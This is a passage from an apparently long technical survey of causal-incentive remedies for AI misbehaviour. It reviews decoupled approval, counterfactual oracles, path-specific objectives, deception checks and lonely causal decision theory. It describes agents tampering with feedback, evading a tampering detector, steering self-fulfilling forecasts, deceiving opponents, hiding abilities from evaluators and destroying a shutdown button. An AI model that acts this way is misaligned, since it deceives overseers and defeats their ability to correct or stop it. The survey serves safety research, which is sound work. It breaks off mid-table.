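The designs so far require the agent to predict or simulate a good deal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) gets a similar effect by changing which action the feedback is about. Its agents learn from approval, which is a supervisor's judgement of how good an action is, including its long-term consequences. The agent maximises approval one step at a time, with a discount factor of 0, so it has no reason to set up later tampering. It may still tamper when it can do so immediately, because the action that corrupts the feedback is then credited with the corrupted score.

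Decoupled approval prevents this as follows:

1. The agent draws two actions independently from its current policy.
2. It carries out the first and asks the supervisor about the second.
3. The answer comes back through a channel that the first action may have corrupted.
4. The training program uses the answer to make the second action more or less likely, and leaves the first alone.

In an example from the paper, useful work deserves an approval of 1 and tampering deserves 0, but tampering adds 10 to whatever score comes back. Under ordinary approval learning, tampering scores 10 and work scores 1. With decoupling, if the agent takes each action half the time, tampering adds an average of 5 to the score for whichever action the agent asks about, so work scores 6 and tampering scores 5. Work stays one point ahead however often the agent tampers, because tampering raises both scores by the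 same average amount.

The cut removes the arrow from an action to the feedback that evaluates it. A second draw from the same policy supplies the imputed state of the feedback channel. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline, although it uses the policy in training as the default, which their conditions exclude. In the example, this can cause trouble because, during periods when the agent favours tampering, it tends both to tamper and to ask about tampering. The extra 10 points therefore come mostly with questions about tampering, even though those questions don't cause them.

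In Q-learning, this correlation undid the benefit of decoupling. Uesato and colleagues corrected for it by giving more weight to questions the agent rarely asks. With the correction, the agent preferred work more than 80% of the time in 98% of runs. It did so in 15% of runs with decoupling alone and in none without decoupling.

The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount for every question. If tampering adds 10 only to answers about tampering, and the agent tampers with probability p, a question about tampering yields an average reward of 10p, compared with 1 for a question about work. Training then favours work only if p is below 0.1. Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption too strong for many real settings, but suggest that the method may still work if such actions are rare enough.

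### The experiments with physical feedback

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where the distance between two blocks encodes each feedback score, and the agent can push the blocks. In the main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple worth 10 lies behind a door that opens when the agent stands on a sensor. The supervisor was a neural network trained on the true rewards and was not designed to penalise tampering. An episode counted as tampering if the true and observed feedback ever differed by more than 10.

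| Training method | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards the agent could not corrupt | 6% | 14.8 |

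(Policy-gradient methods, which include REINFORCE, adjust the probabilities of actions directly.)

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from switching to one-step approval. Decoupling then cut the remaining tampering by more than half with Q-learning and by two thirds with policy gradients. Each result is an average of only two training runs, but tampering rates for the approval agents varied by less than 3% between runs, so the reduction is probably real. Return rose by only 0.3 with policy gradients, which is too small a gain to mean much.

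The detector had worked well on an ordinary agent it hadn't seen before, ending 98% of that agent's episodes. But an agent trained against it learned to move both blocks a little at a time, and tampered without setting it off in 46% of episodes. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on recognising tampering, so an agent can't get around it by learning to evade detection.

In a second task, with a supervisor trained to avoid tampering, decoupling made no clear difference. Approval agents tampered in 1% of episodes without decoupling and in 1% or 3% with it. Uesato and colleagues argue that one-step approval may be enough if opportunities to tamper lie far from the route the agent would take anyway.

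They also generated 1,000 small problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which corruption met the proof's assumption. Decoupled policy gradients reached at least 80% of the supervisor's return in every problem, while ordinary approval did so in 35% of them. This confirms that the theory works where its assumption holds. Corruption in the three-dimensional tasks does not meet the assumption, so those tasks are better evidence for settings where it fails.

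All these results rely on a supervisor whose approval is accurate and takes no effort to obtain. The main experiments ran for about 100 million steps, far more than people could judge one by one. Decoupling also makes each judgement harder, because the supervisor has to imagine the consequences of an action the agent didn't take. An agent that tried something new would get no direct feedback on how it turned out, so unexpected successes would be slow to affect its policy.

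### Tampered inputs and visible reward functions

An agent can also leave the reward function intact and give it misleading input. In another version of the grid, the reward function's only input is the view from the agent's camera, and the agent can tape pictures of diamonds over the lens. Using the current reward function to evaluate the future doesn't help, because that function would reward the pictures too.

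Everitt and colleagues take up Hibbard's 2012 suggestion to calculate the reward from the agent's beliefs about the world instead of from the camera image. This cuts the direct arrow from observation to reward, so observations affect the reward only through the agent's beliefs. An agent that has taped a picture over its lens still believes that the goal area is empty, so it gets no reward. This works only if the reward function interprets the agent's beliefs correctly and the agent has no reason to alter the model that produces them. To meet the second condition, designers again have to choose whether the agent plans around later changes or ignores them.

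The proofs by Everitt and colleagues also assume that the reward function is private, meaning it affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption fails if others can inspect the function. An agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it intends to cooperate.

Suppose a trader gives a free rock to any agent whose reward function favours diamonds. The agent that ignores later changes to its reward function still has the wrong numbers, so it wants rocks. It now gains by resetting the numbers to favour diamonds, because a causal path runs from that action through the new reward function and the trader's gift to reward as measured by its current function. The design cut the arrows from the later reward function to rewards and to the agent's own later actions, but not the arrow to the trader.

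A path-specific objective that treats the reward function as delicate state would cut this path. The agent would evaluate every plan as if the trader saw the numbers that the default action would have left, so it would have no reason to change them. But it would also misjudge what the trader will do whenever its actions change those numbers.

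## A forecaster whose answers change what happens

People who read a forecast can affect the forecaster's score, much as the trader affected the agent's reward by reading its reward function. An oracle is an AI system that only answers questions, and some researchers have proposed oracles as a safer alternative to systems that act on their own. But an oracle can still change the world, because people ask for forecasts so that they can act on them.

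Suppose a company asks an oracle to forecast next month's sales of a product, and the designers penalise the oracle by its squared error. If nobody reads the forecast, sales will be 50. If people read it, shops and customers respond, and sales will be 20 plus 0.8 times the forecast. A forecast of 50 then leads to sales of 60 and a penalty of 100. Only a forecast of 100 leads to no penalty, because x = 20 + 0.8x only at x = 100. A directed path runs from the forecast through the readers' decisions and the sales to the penalty, so the oracle has an instrumental control incentive over sales.

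A forecaster can also reach 100 without aiming for it. A program that uses last month's sales as its next forecast, starting from 50, will forecast 60, then 68, then 74.4, closing a fifth of the remaining gap to 100 each month. *Performative prediction* is the usual name for forecasting that influences what it forecasts. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes the same cycle, in which releasing a model changes the data, engineers retrain it on the new data, and the new release changes the data again.

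### What accuracy scores reward

Designers usually score probability forecasts with a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster does best by reporting its real beliefs. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) notes that most work on these rules assumes forecasts don't affect events, and that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956.

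Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, dropped the assumption. They call a forecast a fixed point if it matches what the forecaster believes will happen once the forecast is out, and they show that the best-scoring forecast is generally not a fixed point. The quadratic rule, a standard proper scoring rule, shows why. If the forecaster reports probability p for an event and the event then has probability q, its expected score is

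q² + (1 − q)² − 2(p − q)²

The last term penalises inaccuracy, but the first two together are larger when the event is close to certain either way. Suppose that reporting p makes the event's true probability q = 0.45 + 0.25p. A report of 60% is accurate and has an expected score of 0.52. A report of 65% raises the true probability only to 61.25% but scores 0.5225, because the event becomes more predictable and this outweighs the small loss of accuracy.

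Sometimes there are several fixed points. In an example from the paper, a newspaper's AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run, and readers decide whether to withdraw their money. Forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% would each be accurate once readers had reacted to them. The quadratic rule gives an expected score of 0.82 for 10% and 90%, and 0.52 for 60%. Among these three, a forecaster maximising its score would therefore choose 10% or 90%, with no preference between a forecast that makes a run unlikely and one that makes it probable.

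Better scoring rules help only partly. For events with two outcomes and a known limit on the forecast's influence, Oesterheld and colleagues construct rules that bring the best report as close to a fixed point as the designers like. But these rules reward accuracy exponentially more at some probabilities than at others, so a system trained on them might forecast badly where the reward is small. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can guarantee arbitrarily small errors. In 948 randomly generated worlds with five outcomes, the average straight-line distance between the best report under the quadratic rule and the resulting probabilities was 0.10. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) gives a simple class of rules that removes the reward for manipulation, but only for two outcomes and particular kinds of influence.

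Training on historical records doesn't directly reward any of this, since those forecasts had no readers. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) lists ways it could arise anyway. A model might search for the forecast with the highest expected score, or engineers might select among models by their results in use, as in Krueger and colleagues' population-based training. A model might also carry a habit learned on data it couldn't influence into a setting where it can influence outcomes, or it might be trained without gradients.

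### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual oracle, which earns reward only for answers that stay hidden:

1. The oracle answers without knowing whether anyone will read the answer.
2. A random draw decides, with some small probability, to hide it. They call this an erasure.
3. If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of 0, and people then read the answer.
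4. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares the two and pays the score.

The reward is I × S(F, o), where F is the outcome, o is the answer, S is a proper scoring rule, and I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise. The best answer is therefore E[F | erasure], the expected outcome given that nobody reads the forecast. For the product, this is 50. When people read that forecast, sales come to 60. The oracle no longer has an incentive to influence sales, but its forecast is 10 too low when people read it.

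The design cuts the first link in the path from the answer to its readers, whereas lonely causal decision theory cuts the last. The imputed value is the outcome that follows when nobody reads the answer. The designers learn it by hiding some answers, so they don't need a simulator. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) draws the oracle with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't, and only the second has an arrow to the reward.

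Armstrong and O'Rourke tested the design with a small neural network that forecast the profits of 26 invented companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. The network learned only from forecasts that were erased before anyone read them, and its error fell to zero on those but not on published ones. When it correctly forecast that a company would make 6 if the forecast went unread, publishing that forecast raised the profit to 7.8. The self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5.

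This inaccuracy matters less when the forecast is a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) notes that people who ask an oracle about future risks want forecasts that will prevent what they predict. Hudson describes a hospital that gives extra care to patients whose forecast risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. No plain forecast is a fixed point, and an oracle that maximises accuracy reports exactly 70%, so these patients get no extra care and 90% of them die. If an unread forecast means ordinary care, a counterfactual oracle reports 90%, the staff respond, and the risk falls to 20%. The forecast is badly wrong, but the patients get the right treatment. However, each erased forecast would leave a patient without the extra care.

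### Ignoring the effect through one channel

The 2016 decision rule mentioned earlier applies the same idea to any channel an agent might exploit. Taylor (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, formalises a suggestion by Chris Olah. Let A be the action, B the channel, C the result and U the utility. For two distributions over actions, d and d′, define

v_d(d′) = E[U(C)], with A ~ d, A′ ~ d′, B ~ P(B | do(A)) and C ~ P(C | do(A′), do(B))

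The action drawn from d determines the channel, and the action drawn from d′ determines everything else. The distribution d satisfies the rule if no d′ scores higher than d itself. The natural distribution for the channel is therefore the one the agent's own behaviour produces.

Taylor's example is an agent with a shutdown button:

| Action | State of the button afterwards | Utility with the button unpressed | Utility with the button pressed |
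|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down at once | unpressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | pressed, by a person | 10 | 0 |
| Destroy the button and make 9 paperclips | unpressed | 9 | 0 |

An ordinary maximiser destroys the button and gets 9. Under Taylor's rule, no single action is acceptable. If the agent always shuts down, the button stays unpressed, so making paperclips would score more. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so shutting down would score more. Only an even mixture of the two is acceptable. That mixture scores 5 in the altered model, but its real utility is always 0, because the agent shuts down when nobody has pressed the button and makes paperclips when someone will.

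In the sales example, the channel is the readers' response. If the oracle's own forecasts supply the natural distribution, the only acceptable forecast is 100. The forecast must be the best one for the outcome it produces, with that outcome held fixed. Oesterheld and colleagues, following earlier work on performative prediction, call this condition performative stability. Such a forecast is accurate even after people read it, and the oracle doesn't choose between fixed points to improve its score. But all three forecasts about the bank meet this condition. A program that repeatedly updates to the latest probability drifts down to 10% if it starts at 50%, and up to 90% if it starts at 70%.

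*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* suggests taking the channel from a distribution fixed in advance. If the default is that nobody reads the forecast, the oracle answers 50, as it does with erasures. But a preset distribution can be far from what actually happens. A commenter imagines an agent whose default is to act at random, which would give people no reason to press the button. The agent would be confident that nobody would press it and would never check whether someone had.

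Another commenter warns against holding the channel fixed by conditioning on it. Suppose the agent plans to press the button itself unless it wins a lottery. If it conditions on the button being unpressed, it becomes certain that it will win. Taylor's formula avoids this by setting B through an intervention, so the button's state is not evidence about the lottery.

The same step makes the agent ignore useful evidence. In an example from the comments on Taylor's post, someone will press the button exactly when a coin lands heads, and the agent sees the coin. Suppose a paperclip is worth 3 if the button is pressed and a staple is worth 2 if it isn't. Making a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails would earn 2.5 on average. Taylor's rule draws B independently of the coin, so the agent always makes paperclips and earns 1.5 on average.

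### Checking hidden answers

In an erasure, a machine has to find out the truth and grade the answer without anyone reading it, so the question must be precise. The event it asks about must also happen. Armstrong and O'Rourke point out that asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if someone tests the treatment after an erasure.

Their argument also assumes that the grader can't be manipulated. This is plausible if the grader subtracts one number from another, but much less so if it is a language model judging a written report, because the report could influence the model even in an erasure.

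Another drawback is that only erased answers are scored, so at an erasure rate of 1%, a thousand scored answers take a hundred thousand questions. Armstrong and O'Rourke's design can put many questions into one erasure and add up the scores, so each erasure yields more scored answers. But people who lose an important answer may ask again in other words. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, observe that the hidden answer is then scored in a world where people have read a forecast on the same subject.

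*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes avoiding this cost by erasing answers only in the model the oracle plans with, so that people can read every real answer. The designers then need a reliable model of what happens when an answer is erased, without the observations that real erasures would have given them.

### Several oracles

Suppose two companies each have a counterfactual oracle and ask about the same product. When the first oracle's answer is hidden, people still read the second's. The first oracle therefore does best by answering 20 plus 0.8 times the second's forecast, and the same holds in reverse. Both conditions are met only when each oracle forecasts 100, the same result as if neither company had used the design. If each company independently hid one answer in ten, the forecasts would settle at about 82.

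Rubi and Johannes illustrate this problem with two AI companies, each asking an oracle about semiconductor prices. Armstrong and O'Rourke had warned about a version of it within one organisation, telling users never to ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure. If the two companies used the same random draw, their answers would stay hidden together and both oracles would answer 50, but the companies are competitors and would have to agree to share it.

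Asking what would happen if the oracle didn't exist can fail too. People who wanted a forecast enough to build one oracle would probably build another, and the answer would then depend on the second oracle's forecast. One commenter suggests having the oracle assume that nobody can ever read any oracle's forecasts. Rubi and Johannes suggest having it assume that people read a simple program's fixed answer. If that answer were 50, the oracle would forecast 60, and actual sales would be 68. The forecast stays close to the real world and the oracle can't steer towards 100, but someone has to choose the simple program.

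### Rewards beyond the scored answer

The proof also requires the oracle to optimise only the score for its present answer. Most of its answers are read but not scored. An oracle that optimised its total score over many questions could use these unscored answers to get easier questions later, without lowering its present score. Rubi and Johannes note that an oracle maximising total accuracy would do best with a rapid stream of easy questions, while one minimising total error would do best if people stopped asking.

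A commenter replied that oracles would obviously be myopic by default. A co-author of the post agreed that this was more likely than not, but said that nothing in the training encourages it and no current method can guarantee it. In experiments by Krueger and colleagues, the learners' own rewards made them myopic but selection between learners undid this, which supports some caution.

### Competing forecasters

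Another remedy is to ask for a separate forecast for each action the readers might take. This removes the forecast's influence on the outcome of a given action, but the oracle can now influence which action the readers choose. In the hospital, it can report a 90% risk without extra care and falsely report an even higher risk with it. The staff then withhold the care, so nobody tests that forecast. Under the quadratic rule, the oracle scores 0.82 instead of the 0.68 it would get if they gave the care.

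Hudson proposes asking at least two forecasters and scoring each by its own accuracy minus the average accuracy of the others. A forecaster then gains nothing by steering the hospital towards the more predictable choice, because greater predictability raises the others' accuracy as much as its own. Hudson proves that, under suitable rules for choosing an action, the hospital takes the best one and the forecasts for that action are honest. Unlike the counterfactual oracle, this method keeps the forecast accurate in the world where people use it. The main proof assumes that all the forecasters know the true probabilities, and the experiments used only a toy environment.

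### Chains of short forecasts

An extremely myopic system, which cares only about reward it will receive soon, has little reason to try hard on a question that resolves months later. *Recursive forecasting* (Arun, April 2026) proposes dividing such a question into a chain of shorter-term forecasts. For a November election, the developers ask the system in August to predict its September forecast, in September to predict its October forecast, and in October to predict the election result. Each forecast is rewarded for matching the next one, and October's for matching the result. If the system could foresee a mistake in a later forecast, its later self would have a reason to avoid it, so the best policy at each step should be to forecast the real result.

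The chain lets a myopic system answer questions about the distant future, but it doesn't remove the incentive to make self-fulfilling forecasts. If people read the last forecast in the sales example, the best last forecast is 100, so the best earlier forecasts of it are also 100. Arun acknowledges the risk with a story in which several AI companies ask the system whether their competitors will remain cautious. The system forecasts a race, each company speeds up in response, and the forecast comes true.

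Arun mentions counterfactual worlds and lonely causal decision theory as possible remedies that would need at least some modification to work here. With erasures, the designers would have to hide the whole chain until the question resolved. If they hid only August's answer, people would still read October's, and August's reward would depend on a forecast that had already influenced them.

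## A signaller that gains by deceiving

A self-fulfilling forecast is at least accurate, so it doesn't mislead its readers. In other situations, an agent gains by giving someone a false belief. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) tests two remedies for this, one of which is a path-specific objective, in two very small games.

In the first game, a signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its type and chooses to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this choice but not the type, and then decides whether to attack. The opponent earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. The signaller earns 2 if the opponent doesn't attack, plus 1 if it defends when strong or retreats when weak.

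If the opponent attacks whenever it sees a retreat, the payoffs are:

| Signaller's policy | When strong | When weak | Signaller's average | Opponent's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Defend if strong, retreat if weak (honest) | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 1 |

A weak signaller gives up 1 by defending but avoids losing 2 to an attack. The opponent can't do better than trust the signal, because nine in ten defenders are strong. Neither player can gain by changing only its own policy, so this is a Nash equilibrium.

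### Belief, intention and deception

Sahbane and colleagues take their definitions from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a 2023 paper by Ward and other co-authors. The definitions refer only to behaviour, so they can apply to a program without any claim about its inner life.

An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that the statement is false. When a weak signaller defends, the opponent holds back, as it would if it had observed that the signaller was strong. It would have attacked if it had observed that the signaller was weak, so it falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

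An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if it wants the outcome enough to explain its choice. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were sure to get the money anyway, he would have no reason to start the fire, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to burn anyway, he would still start the fire, so its destruction is a side effect. In their formal version, an agent that follows policy π intends the value of a variable Y in certain circumstances if, for some alternative policy π′,

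E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with Y held in those circumstances at its value under π]

and no smaller set of variables or circumstances would be enough.

For the signaller, π is always defending and π′ is the honest policy. The honest policy normally earns 2.8, less than the 2.9 from always defending. If the opponent were certain not to attack a weak signaller, the honest policy would earn 3. The signaller therefore intends to prevent an attack when it is weak. When it is strong, both policies defend, so preventing an attack gives it no reason to choose between them.

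A signaller *deceives* an opponent about a statement if it intentionally causes the opponent's decision, the opponent falsely believes the statement, and the signaller doesn't believe it. A weak signaller that defends meets all three conditions. It meets the third because it defends whatever its type, so its behaviour shows no belief that it is strong. By the same test, it doesn't believe that it is weak either, even though it has seen that it is weak.

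The instrumental control incentive concerns whether an optimal agent could gain or lose through its effect on a variable, while intention concerns why an agent chose one policy over another. A strong signaller has the incentive, since its utility would drop from 3 to 1 if the opponent reacted to a defence the way it would react to a retreat. But when the signaller's policy is compared with the honest one, a strong signaller doesn't intend to prevent the attack.

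Ward and colleagues prove that both need the same kind of path, from the agent's decision through the variable to its utility. This requirement also corrects a fault in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 account, under which an agent could intend something it can't affect. In Ward and colleagues' example, a recommender earns reward whenever its app is playing, and some users fall asleep with the app on. The older definition implies that the recommender intends to bring about viewing only in those cases, because they are its best possible outcome.

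### Cutting the arrow from signal to decision

To train the signaller on a path-specific objective, the designers remove the arrow from its action to the opponent's decision and impute that decision. They make the cut at an agent node, as in lonely causal decision theory. The altered model has no path from the signal through the opponent to utility, so in that model the signaller can't intend to influence the opponent.

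If the imputed opponent never attacks, the honest policy scores 3 and always defending scores 2.9. If it always attacks, they score 1 and 0.9. The honest policy scores 0.1 more in both cases because the reward for a suitable action is added to the reward for avoiding an attack. In the real game, the signaller's average falls from 2.9 to 2.8, and the opponent gains the same 0.1.

However, nothing in the altered objective rewards honesty. The signaller becomes honest because the action it prefers happens to reveal its type. If the payoffs changed so that a weak signaller also preferred to defend, the signaller would always defend after the cut, and the opponent would be wrong about every weak signaller, as before. The false belief would be a side effect and wouldn't count as deception, because the signaller would earn 3 by always defending and only 2.9 by being honest even if the opponent were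 certain not to attack.

Other definitions could still count a system as deceptive when it has no intention to deceive. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) bases its definition on the study of animal signals and describes deception as inducing false beliefs to secure outcomes that benefit the system. Removing the intention is not enough if designers care about what people end up believing, whatever the system's reasons.

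### When influence is the only source of reward

In the second game, the signaller sees a number that is 0, 1 or 2 with equal probability. It sends a signal to another player, who sees only the signal and guesses the number. The signaller gets a reward when the guess is right. One time in ten, it gets a larger reward if the guess is the next number up, with 0 following 2. Only the signaller can tell when this is the case.

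Sahbane and colleagues don't give numbers for these payoffs, so suppose a right guess is worth 1 to the signaller and the special wrong guess is worth 2. If the guesser always follows the signal, honest reporting earns the signaller 1. Reporting the next number whenever that has a higher payoff earns 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.1 on average. The guesser still does best to follow the signal, because it is right nine times in ten.

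If the designers cut the arrow from the signal to the guess, the signaller's action no longer affects its score. With a random imputed guess, every policy scores 0.4, whether its signals are honest, deceptive or meaningless, so the agent has nothing to learn. Waiting and pushing tied similarly in the ice-cream example.

The cut lowers the signaller's reward by only 0.1 in the first game because the signaller has another source of reward. In the second game, it removes everything the agent was supposed to do. Sahbane and colleagues point out that an agent trained this way won't learn to persuade, teach or coordinate with a person, since all of these work by influencing what the person does.

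### Checking each policy for deception

Their own remedy keeps the causal path and rejects deceptive policies during training. They call it shielding, a general name for monitoring an agent and replacing unsafe behaviour with something safe. It works as follows:

1. The designers supply a reference policy that they know to be safe.
2. The program plays the game and calculates the best policy it can find.
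3. It tests that policy in every possible circumstance, checking in each one whether the three conditions for deception hold. Intention is judged by comparison with the reference policy.
4. If the policy passes in all of them, it becomes the new reference. Otherwise the old one stays.

Sahbane and colleagues report only whether each agent was deceptive and whether it did as well as possible. The averages below follow from the payoffs above, assuming that the agent with the cut signals at random in the second game.

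| Training | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | deceptive, 2.9 | deceptive, 1.1 |
| Path-specific objective | not deceptive, 2.8 | not deceptive, 0.4 |
| Policy check | not deceptive, 2.8 | not deceptive, 1 |

They conclude that checking tends to earn more than cutting. The only evidence is the second game, since the two methods tie in the first, but the reason for the difference is general. A cut also blocks the honest uses of the signal, which the check allows.

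The check needs much more information, namely the signaller's true type in each circumstance and how the opponent would respond to each signal. The first game has two possible types and the second has six combinations of number and payoff, so trying them all is easy. Twenty unknown yes-or-no facts would give more than a million combinations. Sahbane and colleagues suggest testing a random sample in larger problems, but a sample could miss a rare deception, and both games are built so that the signaller rarely gains by deceiving.

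They also kept the opponent's policy fixed, used single-step games, and chose problems whose best policies are easy to work out without training. They don't know whether the method would reach a good policy in general.

The choice of reference can matter too. Suppose the reference is a signaller that always retreats, which earns very little but doesn't deceive anyone for gain. If the opponent were certain not to attack, always retreating would earn 2.1, still less than the 2.9 from always defending. A check that holds only the opponent's decision fixed would therefore find no intention and allow the deceptive policy. The 2024 definition may detect the intention in this case, because it allows several outcomes together to be the reason for a choice.

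Another difficulty is that the agent may be wrong about the game. Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* that ordinary diagrams of this kind assume all the players share correct beliefs about it. In their example, a person is testing whether an AI system reports its abilities honestly and can already see those abilities. The system wrongly thinks that the person is testing for dangerous abilities and can see only its report. Its best policy in the true game is to be honest, so a check that calculates the best policy in that game would reject nothing. But the actual system would hide its abilities, and the person would refuse to deploy it.

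### Testing intention in language models

Nobody can read off a real system's utility function or its model of the game, so Ward and colleagues give a second definition that uses only behaviour. An observer guarantees the outcome by other means and checks whether the agent changes its behaviour. They apply this definition to the game-playing agent that failed when the coin moved. When researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still ran to the end of the level, so getting the coin was not in itself the reason it went there.

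They also tried the test on GPT-4. When a user reported a possible heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, the model said to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the definition, GPT-4 had intended to get the user medical help.

Another case is harder to interpret. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. Ward and colleagues suggest that the model may not have recognised what it was translating until the user named it, or that the extra sentence made avoiding harm count for more than being helpful. With a language model, guaranteeing an outcome means changing the prompt, which can also affect the model's behaviour for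 other reasons.

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) finds a similar problem with beliefs. Whether a language model's false statement is strategic depends on what the model believes about the given scenario, which is hard to establish.

A single output is even weaker evidence. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses one coin to decide whether to say it will trade on inside information and another to decide whether to say it will admit doing so. A quarter of the time it says it will trade and hide the trade, though nothing in the program favours deception. Shkolnikov proposes comparing two kinds of falsehood, denying a trade that took place and admitting one that didn't. Only the first protects any gains, so a model that favours it much more strongly is probably responding to the benefit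 of misleading someone.

### When the designers don't know the truth

Training can also target the listener's false beliefs without testing whether the speaker intended them. Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, had language models play roles such as a seller describing a house to a buyer. They measured how far the buyer's beliefs ended up from the facts and used that distance as a training signal. They report 77.6% less deception than in other instruction-tuned models. Unlike a cut, this method leaves the seller free to influence the buyer by telling the truth. But the language model that judged the conversations had a list of the house's true features, and designers won't always have such a list.

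Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use causal influence diagrams to study what happens without one. They call an answer honest if it states what the agent considers most probable. In training, an evaluator rewards answers that match its own best guess. In one example, an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect, and the developers hope that the agent will later judge code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find.

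Even if every training label is right, two kinds of agent can earn full reward in training. One reports its own best guess, and the other predicts what the engineer would say. Their answers differ only on code that would fool the engineer. Friedl and colleagues prove that training may produce the second kind if it doesn't favour any of the agents that perform perfectly on the training cases over the others. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an agent can learn to predict, a sufficiently capable agent is certain to be the second kind. This stronger result assumes that the agent's decision affects its reward only directly, not through other variables, so it doesn't cover the two signalling games.

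Friedl and colleagues' results limit both cuts and policy checks, though they discuss neither. The agent that predicts the engineer only has to match the engineer's opinion, not change it. No causal path runs from its answer through that opinion to its reward, so the designers have no such path to cut. A policy check would require knowing whether the code is correct, which the designers can't tell.

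In the first signalling game, a strong signaller defends under both policies, so narrow training cases could hide the difference between them, as they could for the recommender whose posts hardly changed anyone's tastes. The theorem about correct labels shows only that honesty can't be guaranteed. It doesn't establish how often training would go wrong, or rule out methods that examine an agent's internal workings as well as its behaviour.

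## An agent that treats other agents' decisions as beyond its influence

A policy check works only if the designers can define deception and recognise it. In *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, Shimi and Hubinger (2021) doubt that people could do this with a system much more capable than themselves. For example, a program that paints pictures could probably find a work to plagiarise more easily than its overseers could detect the plagiarism. Shimi and Hubinger propose excluding a wider class of behaviour that is easier to specify. Their agent chooses as if nothing it does could change any other agent's decision, so it has no reason to deceive anyone.

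Shimi and Hubinger call this agent myopic, although it has no time limit. They considered one but didn't know how to set it, since a short limit could make the agent useless and a long one would still allow it to deceive. They also cite Krueger and colleagues' finding that a discount factor of zero isn't enough. Their agent can look far ahead and ignores only the effects that pass through agents. A commenter objected that this is hardly myopia, and Shimi offered "selective myopia" as another name.

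### How the rule works

Causal decision theory tells an agent to compare actions by what each would cause. Lonely causal decision theory, or LCDT, makes the same comparison in an altered copy of the agent's causal model:

1. Take the causal model of the situation.
2. Mark every agent node, meaning every node that stands for a decision by a person, another system or the agent's later self.
3. Follow each path from the agent's present action to a marked node, and remove the last arrow, the one that enters the marked node.
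4. Give each of these nodes a distribution that doesn't depend on the action. To do this, the agent uses a prior over its own action, a set of probabilities that it holds fixed while choosing.
5. Find the action with the highest expected utility in the altered model, and carry it out in the real world.

If the prior gives action a′ the probability p(a′), a cut node X gets the distribution

P(X = x) = Σ p(a′) × P(X = x | do(a′)), summed over all actions a′

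Suppose a person opens a door 90% of the time when the agent asks and 20% of the time when it doesn't, and the prior probability that the agent asks is 50%. In the altered model, the person opens the door 55% of the time whether or not the agent asks, so the agent won't ask if asking takes any effort.

The prior affects the choice only if the action affects some later variable along a path with no agent on it, and a cut node also affects that variable. For instance, whether the agent should walk to the door depends on the 55% prior, because getting through depends on both the agent's position and the person's decision.

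The rule can be applied only to a model in which the agents are already marked. How to mark them reliably in a learned model is an open technical question.

### A reward for failing first

Shimi and Hubinger test the rule on a set of small decision problems. Utility in these problems is what a finished agent pursues, not a reward used in training, so they show what an LCDT agent would do but not how to train one.

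In the simplest problem, a person chooses option *a* with probability 1/4 and option *b* otherwise, and the agent earns 1 for making the same choice. The agent's choice doesn't affect the person's, so there is no causal path between them to cut. The agent picks *b*, as an ordinary causal agent would.

A repeated version with five rounds rewards the agent for failing on purpose. In each of the first four rounds, the agent knows what the person will choose and earns 1 for matching it. In the last round, a match earns 10. If the agent was wrong in all four earlier rounds, the person copies its last choice. Otherwise, the person chooses at random.

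| Plan | First four rounds | Last round, on average | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
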